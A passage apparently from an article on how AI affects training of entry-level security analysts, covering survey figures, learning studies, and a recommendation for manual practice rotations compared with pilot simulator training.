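Optimists reply that sorting alerts was a slow way to learn. An analyst might see hundreds of false alarms in a week and no real attack. An AI tutor could present 50 past incidents with known answers, explain each mistake immediately and choose harder cases as the learner improves. ISC2's respondents were split on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning where they work, with 37% saying it had and 36% saying it had not. More than half (53%) thought AI was creating new kinds of entry-level jobs.

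The consortium supports this view with a study by Lira and colleagues, in which people who practised with AI put in less effort but performed better in later tests without it. That study was about writing, and its result may not carry over to security, because a learner can see everything that matters in a rewritten paragraph, while an analyst often has to notice what is missing from a log. The results in programming are less encouraging. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, AI hints gave beginners an advantage that disappeared when the hints were removed. AI probably speeds up learning for people who ask it for explanations, as the successful novice in the campus capture-the-flag contest did, and slows it down for people who use it to avoid the work.

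Faster training also wouldn't solve the whole problem. In the imaginary country, a tutor that cut the five years to two would deliver the 30 new experts sooner, but there would still be only 30 a year. To reach 50, the tutor would have to raise the share of the 60 beginners who become experts from 50% to 83%, or make training so cheap that companies hired more beginners. Alternatively, AI could make each expert so productive that the country needs fewer of them. But if AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can judge and repair them, the country could just as easily need more experts.

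The consortium recommends that junior staff do some basic tasks by hand in dedicated rotations and check the work of AI agents the rest of the time. It compares this with airline pilots, who still rehearse engine failures in simulators at intervals set by regulation. Every airline has to pay for that training, so none can undercut its competitors by skipping it. A security team that gives its juniors a day a week of manual practice has no such protection against competitors that don't, unless customers, insurers or regulators start to ask for it.
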